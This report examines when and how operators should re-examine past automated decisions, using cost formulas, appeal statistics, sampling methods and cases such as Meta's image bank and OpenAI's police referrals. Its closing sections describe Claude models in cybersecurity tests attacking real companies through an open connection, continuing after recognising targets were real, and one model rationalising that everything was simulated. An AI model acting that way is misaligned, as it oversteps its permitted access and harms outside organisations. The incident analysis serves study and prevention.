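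The least realistic assumption is that reviewers find every error. The effect of dropping it depends on why they miss errors. Suppose they miss half at random, and each review covers old decisions as well as new ones. Once the number of missed errors stabilizes, reviewers find as many errors each time as the system has made since the last review, and miss the same number. The average harm is then 3hT/2 a day, three times what it would be at the same interval if they found every error. The best interval falls to √(2c/3h), about 18 days, and the total cost rises to about $2,191 a day. In practice the interval would probably be a little longer, since rechecking old decisions adds to the cost of each review.

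Now suppose every review misses the same half of the errors because the records lack the information needed to detect them. Reviews can only affect the other five errors a day, so h is effectively $20 and the best interval lengthens to about 45 days. After a year there are 1,825 undetected errors, costing $7,300 a day, and no review schedule will reduce that cost. Missing half the errors can therefore be a reason to review more often or less often. When inadequate records are the cause, the operator should spend the money on improving them.

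### What official rules require

Official rules mostly cover periodic review of the system rather than of the decisions it has already made. A bank could validate its lending model every year without reconsidering any of the loans it refused.

The 2023 text of Canada's directive on automated decision-making requires departments to monitor a system's outcomes on a schedule, and to update its impact assessment both on a schedule and whenever its functions or scope change. Departments choose both intervals, and the directive sets none for re-examining individual decisions. A person who wants a decision changed has to challenge it. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen testing and monitoring. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) had proposed that departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and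 cases where staff overrode the system, and use these records to find and correct problems. The records would give reviewers useful leads, but the proposal doesn't mention reopening other decisions with the same fault.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life, to check that the system still complies with the Act. The article requires providers to monitor the system but sets no fixed interval for reviewing individual decisions.

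The American rule that banks review their models at least once a year is no longer in force. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 guidance known to banks as SR 11-7. Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, when a bank validates a model depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and the limits of the data. How often the bank monitors a model depends partly on whether new data have become available and how important the model is to the bank's decisions.

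The new guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it wouldn't cover a language model that decides which accounts to restrict, even at a bank. The agencies plan to request information on banks' use of these kinds of AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, one of the other two regulators.

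Canada has lengthened its interval for reviewing the directive, and the American regulators have dropped theirs for reviewing models. The interval formula supports some of this flexibility, because costs and error rates differ between systems. But without a set date, a skipped review is harder for outsiders to detect. An operator can keep both advantages by choosing its own interval, writing down the reasons and publishing the date of the next review.

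### What repeated reviews find

Neither Canada's directive nor the new American guidance gives a figure for how many wrong decisions a scheduled review is likely to find. Bitar and colleagues report that the first, third and fourth reviews of Canada's directive itself led to amendments, and the second led to guidelines. But a team told to review a rule can nearly always find some wording to improve, and these results don't show how many people received a wrong decision.

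An operator therefore has to measure how many errors each of its reviews finds, and a drop in that number is easy to misread. Suppose 200 of the example's 2,000 flags are wrong, and reviewers go back over the flags four times, finding half the remaining errors each time.

| Pass | Errors found | Errors remaining | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 1.4% |
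| 4 | about 12 | about 13 | 0.7% |

The reversal rate falls by a factor of seven, even though the system has made no new decisions and its original error rate was 10%. The fourth pass takes almost as much reading as the first but corrects only about an eighth as many errors, so the reviewers would probably do more good by reviewing newer decisions.

Decisions that have become outdated can raise the yield again. If banks withdrew their stolen-card reports on 20 of the restricted accounts before the fourth pass, reviewers would overturn about 32 decisions instead of 12, even if they were no better at finding errors. The operator should count outdated decisions separately from errors so that it can tell whether a rising yield is due to better reviewing or changed circumstances.

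If reviewers miss the same half of 200 wrongly flagged accounts every time, the first review finds 100 errors and the next three find none. The operator would see three clean reviews in a row while the other 100 accounts remained restricted.

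## Deciding which new information reopens past decisions

Between scheduled reviews, an operator keeps learning things that cast doubt on past decisions. For example, a bank reports a stolen card, or an engineer finds that a look-up has been failing for weeks. Reopening every related decision each time would leave reviewers little time for other work and lead them to overturn some sound decisions by mistake, but always waiting for the next scheduled review could leave people wrongly restricted for months. Deciding beforehand which kinds of information trigger a re-evaluation, and how many past decisions each kind puts in doubt, helps the operator avoid both problems.

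### Seven kinds of trigger

All the examples in this table except the last come from the invented abuse-detection system.

| Trigger | Example | Finding it can support | Other decisions with the same cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fact | A restricted sender turns out to be a registered charity | Error if a required check would have found the fact, otherwise outdated | Often none |
| Later outcome | The owner of an account left alone commits fraud | Bad outcome | Unknown, because harm doesn't identify a cause |
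| Defect in the system or its data | The charity look-up timed out all quarter | Error | Every decision that relied on the faulty part |
| Changed rule or threshold | The operator raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 | Outdated | Every decision between the old line and the new one |
| Better detector | A new classifier finds abuse that the old one missed | Usually error | Possibly any decision the old detector made |
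| Rising reversal rate | 19 of 100 appeals succeed in a month instead of the usual ten | Error or outdated | Unknown until someone finds the cause |
| Incident at another organisation | Another company's agents attack real systems during a test | None by itself | Possibly none |

A missed fact usually concerns one account, but the reason the system missed it may affect many. Suppose a restricted sender writes in with a charity registration number. If the look-up ran but the register still listed the charity under an old name, the restriction was sound given the information available at the time. It is now outdated because the operator has learned something the required checks couldn't have found. Few other accounts will have the same problem. But if the look-up timed out, the restriction was an error when the system made it, and the same defect may affect every sender of bulk messages that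 quarter. The reviewer should find out which happened before closing the case.

Harm attracts more attention than any other trigger, but by itself it supports only a finding of bad outcome. In the earlier example, an operator leaves 5,000 accounts alone, estimating that about one in 1,000 will do serious harm. It therefore expects about five harmful cases, and a sixth would be almost no evidence against the estimate. But if the estimate were right, chance would produce 15 or more cases in only about one of every 4,400 groups this size, so after 15 cases the operator should doubt the estimate and reconsider the rule for all 5,000 accounts. Even a single harmful outcome is a good reason to read that account's file, because reviewers have few other ways to discover that leaving an account alone was the wrong decision. They will need to guard against hindsight bias when they read it.

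Defects are easier to trace. If the decision records include software versions and look-up results, the operator can list every decision that relied on the faulty part. Many of those decisions may still be right. For example, a failed charity look-up changes the answer only for senders that are charities.

A changed threshold also identifies the past decisions it affects. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 flags had scores between 0.80 and 0.85. Raising the threshold to 0.85 makes all 300 outdated. Some may also have been errors, but the new threshold doesn't show which. When an operator relaxes a rule, reopening old decisions helps the people it restricted. But reopening them after tightening a rule imposes new restrictions on people who relied on the old answer, and the law may limit this.

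A better detector can cast doubt on old decisions by clearing people whom the old one flagged or by catching abuse that the old one missed. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in early tests it flagged 48% fewer images but detected the same number of abusive ones. If it caught the same abusive images as before, the images it no longer flagged were all false alarms. An operator could therefore use such a tool to recheck old flags, but these figures give no reason to expect that it would find abuse the earlier tools missed. The article mentions no plan to reopen old flags.

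When a new detector finds abuse in an account that the old one passed, the old decision usually counts as a decision-time error, even if no detector available at the time could have done better. This is because the definition depends on the information and the rule, and the evidence of abuse was already in the file. The error doesn't imply that anyone was careless, and reviewers should note in the log when the old system was not good enough.

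When another organisation reports an incident, an operator can look for similar cases in its own records, as Anthropic did when it searched its test runs after a disclosure by OpenAI. The first step is to check whether the two organisations share the relevant model, supplier, test design or rule. Reviewers can't conclude anything about the operator's own decisions until they find a case in its records. A rival chatbot company that read about Tumbler Ridge could start by counting the users it had banned for violence without considering a referral to the police.

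### When a class of decisions is worth reopening

A trigger gives the operator a class of decisions to consider, namely all those that share the suspected cause. Whether to reopen the class depends on what re-examining one of its members is likely to achieve. Let p be the chance that re-examination leads to a right correction, B the benefit of that correction, and c the cost of re-examining one decision. Reviewers make mistakes too, so let f be the chance that they overturn a decision that should have stood, and H the harm this does. The expected gain per decision is then:

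pB − c − fH

Suppose B and H are $500 each, c is $12 and f is 0.5%. Wrong reversals cost an average of $2.50 per decision (0.5% of $500), so each re-examination has to produce more than $14.50 in benefits. If p is 4%, it produces $20, a net gain of $5.50, but if p is 2%, it produces only $10, a net loss of $4.50. Re-examination breaks even when p is about 2.9% ($14.50 ÷ $500).

The next table applies these values to the example quarter, assuming that reviewers find every error, that 400 of the flags were for bulk messages and had a failed look-up, and that 60 of those 400 senders were registered charities.

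| Class | p | Gain per decision | Decisions | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags for bulk messages with a failed look-up | 15% | $60.50 | 400 | $24,200 |
| All flags | 10% | $35.50 | 2,000 | $71,000 |
| All accounts left alone | 0.5% | −$12.00 | 98,000 | −$1,176,000 |

The accounts that the system left alone, shown in the last row, contain 71% of all the errors. Reading all 98,000 would uncover 490 errors, but the reviewers would also wrongly restrict about 490 accounts (0.5% of 98,000). The harm would cancel out the benefit, and the operator would still have to pay for the review, which may seem to justify ignoring these accounts.

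Searching a narrower class can be worthwhile. Suppose a better detector picks out 60% of the 490 accounts that the system missed, along with 1% of the other 97,510. Of the 1,269 accounts it picks out, 294, or 23%, should be flagged. Reading all 1,269 would gain about $101 per account, before the cost of running the detector.

In practice p is lower than the error rate, because reviewers miss some errors and can't correct others. If they found only half the wrong flags, p for all flags would be 5% and the gain would fall from $35.50 to $10.50 per decision.

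The benefit of a correction also tends to shrink with time. If an account's owner has moved to another service after a year of restriction, lifting the restriction may be worth only $100. The break-even point is then 14.5%, so reopening all the flags is no longer worthwhile. Using the same formula can therefore perversely reward an operator for postponing a worthwhile review until it is no longer justified.

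Some costs don't depend on the number of decisions. If writing the database query and training the reviewers costs $5,000, a class with a gain of $5.50 per decision must contain at least 910 decisions to cover that cost.

The operator rarely knows p in advance but can estimate it by reading a random sample from the class. If four of 100 sampled decisions are wrong, the best estimate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 10%. That range includes the break-even point of 2.9%, so for a large class, reading more decisions before deciding would make sense.

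The formula also leaves out who caused the error. If the operator's own bug restricted a charity, many people would say that the operator owes it a correction even when finding the mistake costs more than the correction is worth. And B and H are much harder to estimate when a decision could lead to a death or bring armed police to someone's door. Even then, the formula can clarify a disagreement. If the cost of reading is small enough to ignore, reopening is worthwhile when p/f exceeds H/B. For instance, if a right correction does 100 times as much good as a wrong reversal does harm, the operator can accept up to 100 wrong reversals for each right correction.

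### Using the reversal rate on appeal

Appeals can reveal a problem that nobody has identified. Suppose reviewers normally reverse 10% of the decisions that users appeal, and 100 appeals arrive each month. On average ten succeed, but the number varies by chance, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread around the average) of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 3. The operator could investigate whenever at least 19 appeals succeed in a month, which is three standard deviations above the average (10 + 3 × 3).

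If nothing has changed, 19 or more reversals will occur by chance in about one month in 220, or once in 18 years. An operator that tracks 20 categories of decisions separately, each with 100 appeals a month, should expect a false alarm about every 11 months. That seems tolerable, since a false alarm requires only a brief investigation.

The rule is less good at catching a real increase in the reversal rate quickly. If the underlying rate doubles to 20%, the count will reach 19 in about 64% of months. If the rate rises to 15%, the count will reach 19 in only about one month in six. Combining six months of appeals makes the smaller rise easier to detect, because the threshold is then about 82 reversals out of 600, or 13.7%, and a rate of 15% would usually cross it.

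The people who appeal are not a random sample of the people affected, so the success rate can change when the system hasn't. Suppose that, of the 100 monthly appeals, ten come from users the system wrongly restricted and 90 from users it rightly restricted. A charity federation then tells its members how to appeal, and the number of appeals from wrongly restricted users rises to 30. Now 30 of 120 appeals (25%) succeed, which is above the line of 22 successes for that many appeals, even though the system is making no more errors than before. The investigation would still be worthwhile, because it would show that many wrongly restricted users had not been appealing.

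A steady reversal rate can also mislead. If a bug locks people out of both their accounts and the appeal form, the errors it causes will never appear in the figures. And an alarm that detects increases won't go off if the reversal rate has always been too high.

In one case at Meta, almost all the appeals were evidence of the same faulty database entry. In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone with batons. Meta's software removed it 16 months later because it matched an image Meta had mistakenly added to a bank of pictures that the software deletes automatically. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, reported in September 2022 that 215 users had appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98% of them had won. Yet Meta left the image in the bank until the case reached the Board.

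So reviewers kept correcting the same error while the software kept repeating it. A company-wide reversal rate would hardly have revealed the problem, because 215 appeals are a negligible share of Meta's total. But counting reversals separately for each image in the bank would have made it obvious. At a usual reversal rate of 10%, about 22 of the 215 appeals would have succeeded, rather than the roughly 211 that did.

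The Board recommended that Meta re-assess images whose removal leads to many appeals, many of them successful, set a time limit for removing wrong entries from the banks, and publish the banks' error rates. After Meta accepted that the cartoon broke no rule, it also restored other posts that the bank had wrongly removed.

Meta has since changed its automated enforcement more broadly. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced that the company would act on less severe violations only after somebody reported them. Automated scanning would focus on illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism and fraud, and Meta would require a much higher confidence level before its software removed anything. Meta also assigned extra staff to appeals. These changes should prevent some new mistakes, but they don't include a procedure for rechecking old entries in a bank.

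### What was new in the Tumbler Ridge case

The OpenAI case involves several triggers that are easy to confuse. About a dozen employees debated the messages that led OpenAI to ban Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 without telling the police, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. After the shooting, OpenAI gave the Royal Canadian Mounted Police information about her use of ChatGPT.

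By the end of February 2026, OpenAI had the following information that it had lacked when it made the June decision.

| New information | When it became available | Decision it concerns | Finding it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser referral criteria | Possibly months before the shooting | Not telling the police in June 2025 | Outdated |
| The shooting | February 10, 2026 | Not telling the police in June 2025 | Bad outcome |
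| The second account | After the police named the shooter | Letting the second account operate | Error, if a required check failed |

O'Leary wrote in her letter of February 26 that OpenAI had worked with outside experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria. If the new, looser criteria were in force before February 10, OpenAI had a reason, before anyone was hurt, to reopen its old decisions not to refer users. OpenAI has said that Van Rootselaar's case would have met the new criteria. O'Leary doesn't mention any re-examination of old decisions.

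But the criteria may have come later. WTOP reports that British Columbia Premier David Eby said OpenAI had told his government that the police would have heard about the account if the changes had been in place before the killings, which suggests they weren't. A reviewer would need to know when staff began to apply the new criteria, and O'Leary's letter doesn't give that date.

A new rule is easy to overlook as a trigger because it produces no victim or complaint. The change O'Leary describes would also be hard to detect if the decision record contained only OpenAI's one-line standard for contacting the police. After the shooting, OpenAI gave that standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* (2026). In April 2026 OpenAI still described the standard in nearly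 the same words. According to O'Leary, the change was in how staff judge whether a user poses such a risk.

The second account raises doubts about a separate set of decisions that let other banned users return. O'Leary promised to strengthen the system that detects returning users and to periodically reassess the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use to detect potential violence. A better system might find people who had already come back, but she didn't promise to search for them. Reassessing a threshold can change past decisions only if OpenAI applies the new threshold to old cases.

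### The request to re-examine a year of flagged messages

O'Leary's letter didn't satisfy the Canadian government. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Solomon responded that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying out the commitments. He spoke to Altman on March 4. The minister's request for a retroactive review covered every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

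In a statement after the call, reported by CKOM, Solomon said that OpenAI would promptly give the RCMP any missed cases that it would have referred under its new standards. In this report's terms, he was asking for a review of outdated decisions, triggered by a rule change. The review would also find any decision-time errors in the same files, but only if reviewers checked each case against both the old and new criteria.

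Only Solomon has described an agreement. Osman reports that, according to Solomon, Altman told him the reassessments were already under way. OpenAI wouldn't comment to Osman on the request. In an email to BetaKit, a company spokesperson listed other steps but didn't specifically confirm this one. In *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026), Engadget said it didn't know whether OpenAI had agreed to the retroactive part. None of this coverage includes a denial from OpenAI.

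The scope is also unclear. Reporting missed cases to the RCMP makes sense for users in Canada, but the request as Osman describes it covers every flagged message and leaves out those the system failed to flag. It is unclear from the reports whether OpenAI would reread whole conversations or only the flagged messages, although a user's intentions may be clear only from the surrounding text.

Neither OpenAI nor the Canadian government appears to have published any result. In April, Solomon said Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). That report doesn't appear to be public either. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI. The suit alleges that the company never delivered promised safety reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI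 Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI refers cases in which harm is imminent, but even with a complete file, a message from eleven months ago is poor evidence of what its author will do this week. A reviewer can ask whether OpenAI would have referred the user at the time under the new criteria, which is how Solomon put it, or whether the user poses a risk now, and in many cases the answers will differ. Someone who wrote an alarming message last spring and has done nothing since may be much less dangerous than the message suggested, or may have moved to another account or service. Before calling the police, the reviewer would want current information, which OpenAI may not have if it banned the user.

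### How readily to tell the police

OpenAI reportedly used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement, or about four to eight a quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, and Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, both report a company statement that it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. That is at least a 27-fold increase if the figures are comparable.

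The earlier and later figures may count different things, since the first comes from the Wall Street Journal's sources, as relayed by Mint, and the second from OpenAI. Rijo also points out that OpenAI gave no earlier quarter for comparison and no number of users or conversations. Looser criteria could explain much of the rise, but so could more users or better detection. The total also can't confirm that the retroactive review took place, since OpenAI hasn't said how many referrals, if any, came from old flags.

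The argument for referring more users to the police is that a company may be the only one that knows about a threat, and banning a user doesn't warn anyone. Mint reports that some OpenAI employees thought the company routinely failed to alert the police about dangerous users. OpenAI had already referred at least one similar case, a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be using ChatGPT to plan a shooting. At a summer 2025 meeting where staff discussed about ten cases, OpenAI's legal team argued for more privacy.

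Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has made the most developed argument against lowering the standard. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he warns that if the standard is too low, users could face police investigations or worse over what they write in private. He also expects the duty to spread to email and other services, because internet companies handle almost everything people write. Amber Mac, a technology commentator, rejects the comparison with email. According to BetaKit, she argues that chatbots are different because their designers make them agreeable and persuasive, which could be deadly in the wrong hands.

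The disagreement is partly about numbers that nobody has published. If the operator in the earlier example referred all 5,000 accounts with the suspicious pattern to the police, about five would belong to people who were going to do harm and 4,995 to people who weren't. There would be 999 false alarms for each useful referral, and the police wouldn't always prevent the harm. Supporters of wider referral can reply that trained reviewers don't refer everybody who fits a pattern. If reviewers could narrow the 5,000 down to 50 and keep four of the five dangerous users, there would be fewer than 12 false alarms for each useful referral. Many people who would reject referring all 5,000 accounts would accept that rate.

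This calculation leaves out some of the harm that worries Geist. Users who know that a company may reread a year of their messages under a new standard may stop discussing violent thoughts or fears at all, even with a chatbot that might have directed them to help. The practice of re-examination can therefore harm people even if nobody ever refers them. This is a reason to reopen a narrow class, such as accounts already banned for violence, before rereading every flagged message.

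A case in Brazil shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether a referral was right. OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to a news report about a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. Without ChatGPT's replies, a court would have trouble judging what he meant. The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have wrongly put a man in custody for nearly two months.

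Geist thinks people should judge OpenAI on its process and on whether it followed that process, which is close to asking whether it made a decision-time error. A company that followed a bad rule would pass that test, but Geist also wants companies to disclose their standards in full, so that others can criticize the rule, and to publish annual totals of their disclosures to the authorities. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026, so it may leave out a re-examination that was under way in March. Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't listed the figures the report will include.

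## Finding the decisions to review in a large archive

A trigger or a scheduled date can make tens of thousands of past decisions due for review, far more than reviewers can read. How reviewers choose which decisions to read determines how many errors they find and what they can conclude about the decisions they don't read. The table compares four methods of choosing, assuming reviewers recognise every error they read. A missed account is an abusive account that the system took no action against.

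| Method | Records read | Wrong flags found | Missed accounts found | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all accounts | 1,000 | 2 | 5 | An estimate of the overall error rate |
| Separate samples of flags and of accounts left alone | 500 + 500 | 50 | 2 or 3 | An estimate for each type of decision |
| Targeted search of bulk-message flags with a failed look-up | 400 | 60 | 0 | A list of cases, but no estimate |
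| Screen over all accounts left alone | 2,342 | 0 | 392 | A longer list, and an estimate if reviewers test the screen |

### Random samples

In a random sample, every record has the same chance of selection, so the share of errors in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the archive. A sample of 1,000 accounts would contain about 20 flagged accounts, two of them flagged wrongly, and about 980 unflagged accounts, five of which the system should have flagged. Those seven errors give an estimate of 0.7%, close to the true rate of 0.69%.

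The estimate is rough, though. At the 95% confidence level, seven errors are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The error rate for flags alone is even less certain, since two wrong flags out of 20 could reflect a rate of 1% or 30%. About one such sample in seven would contain no wrong flags.

Random sampling is also a slow way to find people who need a correction, because it finds only seven of the 690 errors. But it can turn up kinds of error that nobody thought to look for.

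### A separate sample for each type of decision

Reading 500 flags and 500 unflagged accounts takes about as much work as reading 1,000 random records. The reviewer finds about 50 wrong flags, enough to estimate the error rate among flags to within about two and a half percentage points, but only two or three missed accounts.

To estimate the archive's overall error rate, the operator needs to weight each group's error rate by its share of the archive: 2% × 10% + 98% × 0.5% = 0.69%. Simply combining the two samples would give about 52 errors in 1,000 records, or 5%, which is more than seven times the true figure, because flags make up half of the records read but only 2% of the archive. Each missed account in the sample represents 196 in the archive (98,000 ÷ 500), so finding three instead of two raises the estimated number of missed accounts from 392 to 588.

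About one time in 12, the 500 accounts left alone will include no missed accounts, and the operator may conclude that its system misses nothing. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n records is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 500, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. Finding no errors in 500 records is therefore compatible with an error rate near 0.6%, or about 585 missed accounts, more than the 490 the system actually missed. For other sample sizes, three divided by the number of records is approximately the error rate at which the chance of finding no errors is 5%.

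Larger samples improve the estimate slowly. To measure a rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, reviewers would have to read about 16,000 of the 98,000 records. Dividing the archive more finely can work better. Suppose 8,000 of the accounts left alone scored just below the threshold, and 400 of the 490 missed accounts were among them. A sample of 500 from those 8,000 would contain about 25 missed accounts. The operator would still need a separate sample of the other 90,000 accounts to estimate the rate among them.

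### Targeted searches

A targeted search selects records because something suggests they are wrong. Reading the 400 bulk-message flags with a failed look-up finds 60 wrongly restricted charities, but that 15% error rate applies only to those 400 flags. If the operator assumed the same rate for all 2,000 flags, it would estimate 300 wrong flags instead of 200.

When a suspicious class of decisions is too large to read in full, software can rank the decisions for review. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) uses this method to look for discrimination. The software scores each candidate twice, once as they are and once with protected characteristics such as sex and race changed to those of the favored group. Candidates whose scores change most go to the top of the list. On public data sets used in place of hiring records, reviewing 5% of decisions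 this way found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a review that selected people by group membership.

Those results depend on how Barach defines harm. A candidate counts as harmed if the same change of characteristics would reverse the rejection, so the test partly defines the cases it finds. The 55% excludes anyone the system rejected unfairly for another reason. Barach also acknowledges that the method can't detect bias through characteristics it isn't set to change.

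An earlier version of the method ranked candidates by how much of their score came from protected characteristics, and it did worse than chance at finding decisions that would change. A candidate far below the cutoff may get a large share of their score from those characteristics and still have no chance of a different result. Similarly, if an account openly sold stolen card numbers, a failed charity look-up is a poor reason to reread its file.

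### Screens over every record

Reviewers can also run a screen over the whole archive and read only the records it selects. Suppose a screen over the 98,000 accounts left alone catches 80% of the 490 missed accounts and wrongly selects 2% of the other 97,510. It selects about 2,340 records, of which 392 are missed accounts and about 1,950 are false alarms. One in six selected records is a missed account, compared with one in 200 before the screen. Reading the selected records at $12 each costs about $28,000, compared with about $1.2 million for all 98,000, but the screen doesn't catch the other 98 missed accounts.

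Most of the records reviewers read are false alarms. If the screen wrongly selected 5% of the ordinary accounts instead of 2%, reviewers would have to read about 5,270 records to find the same 392 cases. A smaller share of the selected records are real cases when errors are rarer. If the archive had 49 missed accounts instead of 490, the original screen would still select about 2,000 records, and only one in 50 would be a real case.

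The people reading the selected records can also dismiss real cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged some of the simulated tasks used to train the company's models as flawed, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. In the example, if readers wrongly dismissed one real case in ten, they would find about 353 missed accounts instead of 392.

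### Testing a screen

Reviewers can estimate how many cases the screen missed by planting known ones, since reading the selected records doesn't show this. They might add 100 confirmed abusive accounts to the archive, disguised as ordinary records, and count how many the screen selects. If it selects 80, it catches about 80% of such cases, with a plausible range of 71% to 87%. Dividing the 392 real cases it found by 0.8 gives an estimate of 490 real abusive accounts in the archive, with a range of roughly 450 to 550.

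This works only if the planted cases resemble the hidden ones. Planted cases are usually easier to detect, because something has already exposed them. If the screen caught 80% of the planted cases but only half of the hidden ones, it would find 245 missed accounts. Dividing by 0.8 would give an estimate of 306, far below the true 490.

Reviewing a random sample of the unselected records helps guard against this mistake. In the example, the screen leaves about 95,660 records unselected, including 98 missed accounts. A sample of 1,000 would contain one of them on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. If reviewers found none, there could still be about 286 missed accounts, but the result would suggest that the screen had caught more than half of the total. Reviewers can measure a screen's performance with much less reading by planting cases, but planted cases can't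 reveal a kind of abuse that nobody knew to plant.

### Anthropic's review of July 2026

Anthropic had to find a handful of harmful runs in a much larger archive. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic began checking whether its own Claude models had reached the internet from tests it believed were sealed off.

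| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts its review, finds signs of possible internet access and stops all cybersecurity tests |
| July 24 | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular, the partner whose test environments were involved, and contacts the affected organisations |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its findings |

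Anthropic selected 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and used an AI agent to search them. In six runs, Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Four runs affected the same organisation and the other two each affected a different one, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

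A small random sample would almost certainly have missed these six runs, which were only one in every 23,500. A sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of them, and Anthropic would have needed a sample of about 55,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished, though it monitored some high-risk tests, sometimes in real time.

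The six runs don't give a failure rate for Anthropic's tests in general, because the company chose the 141,006 runs for their possible internet access. They also don't give a rate for tests with a working connection, because Anthropic's July account doesn't include the number of runs that had one.

Anthropic says that, besides real-time monitoring, validating every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also says that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Checking the network logs may have been easiest. Only a few runs did harm, but if the wrong setting left the connection open in every run of a test, reviewers could have found the problem in the logs from a handful of runs. Reviewers looking for a rare harm can often save effort by searching for a more common condition that makes the harm possible.

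### The wrong setting and the models' judgements

In all six runs, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompt told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but somebody had left a connection open, and Claude used it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests* attributes the setup error to the partner, while Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between the two companies. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction saying that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their test environment.

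The wrong setting gave the models access to real systems, but they responded differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target, and continued after acknowledging in its written reasoning that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems. It had considered that the internet might be real, but then reasoned that everything was simulated after all. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

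In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own behaviour). It pointed out that the models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, so they arguably had reason to treat what they found as a simulation.

By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment, and it now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. To test Mythos 5's stated belief, researchers showed the outputs it had received during its run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

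Researchers also replayed the internal model's run from the point where it had stopped. The model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. In July, Anthropic had cited the model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism, but that decision may have been luck.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, seems to have assumed that it had permission, and it almost never checked. In the original version of one replay, it took some action against the real company about 69% of the time. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced the figure to about 23%.

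Anthropic now says that the incidents involved the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, though it still believes that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the incidents reflect a problem with the supply of tests rather than independent model failures, because one partner built all the tests involved. The shared partner explains why several models had the opportunity to do harm, but not why they continued after seeing evidence that their targets were real.

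Another incident in July supports the view that the setting was only part of the problem. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection left open by mistake can't explain the attempt. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often continued in AISI's tests even after it was told that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

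### The incident that the first search did not cover

On September 9, Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a fourth incident. The model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the run took place in January 2026. Anthropic's July search had not covered it because the search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company found those transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

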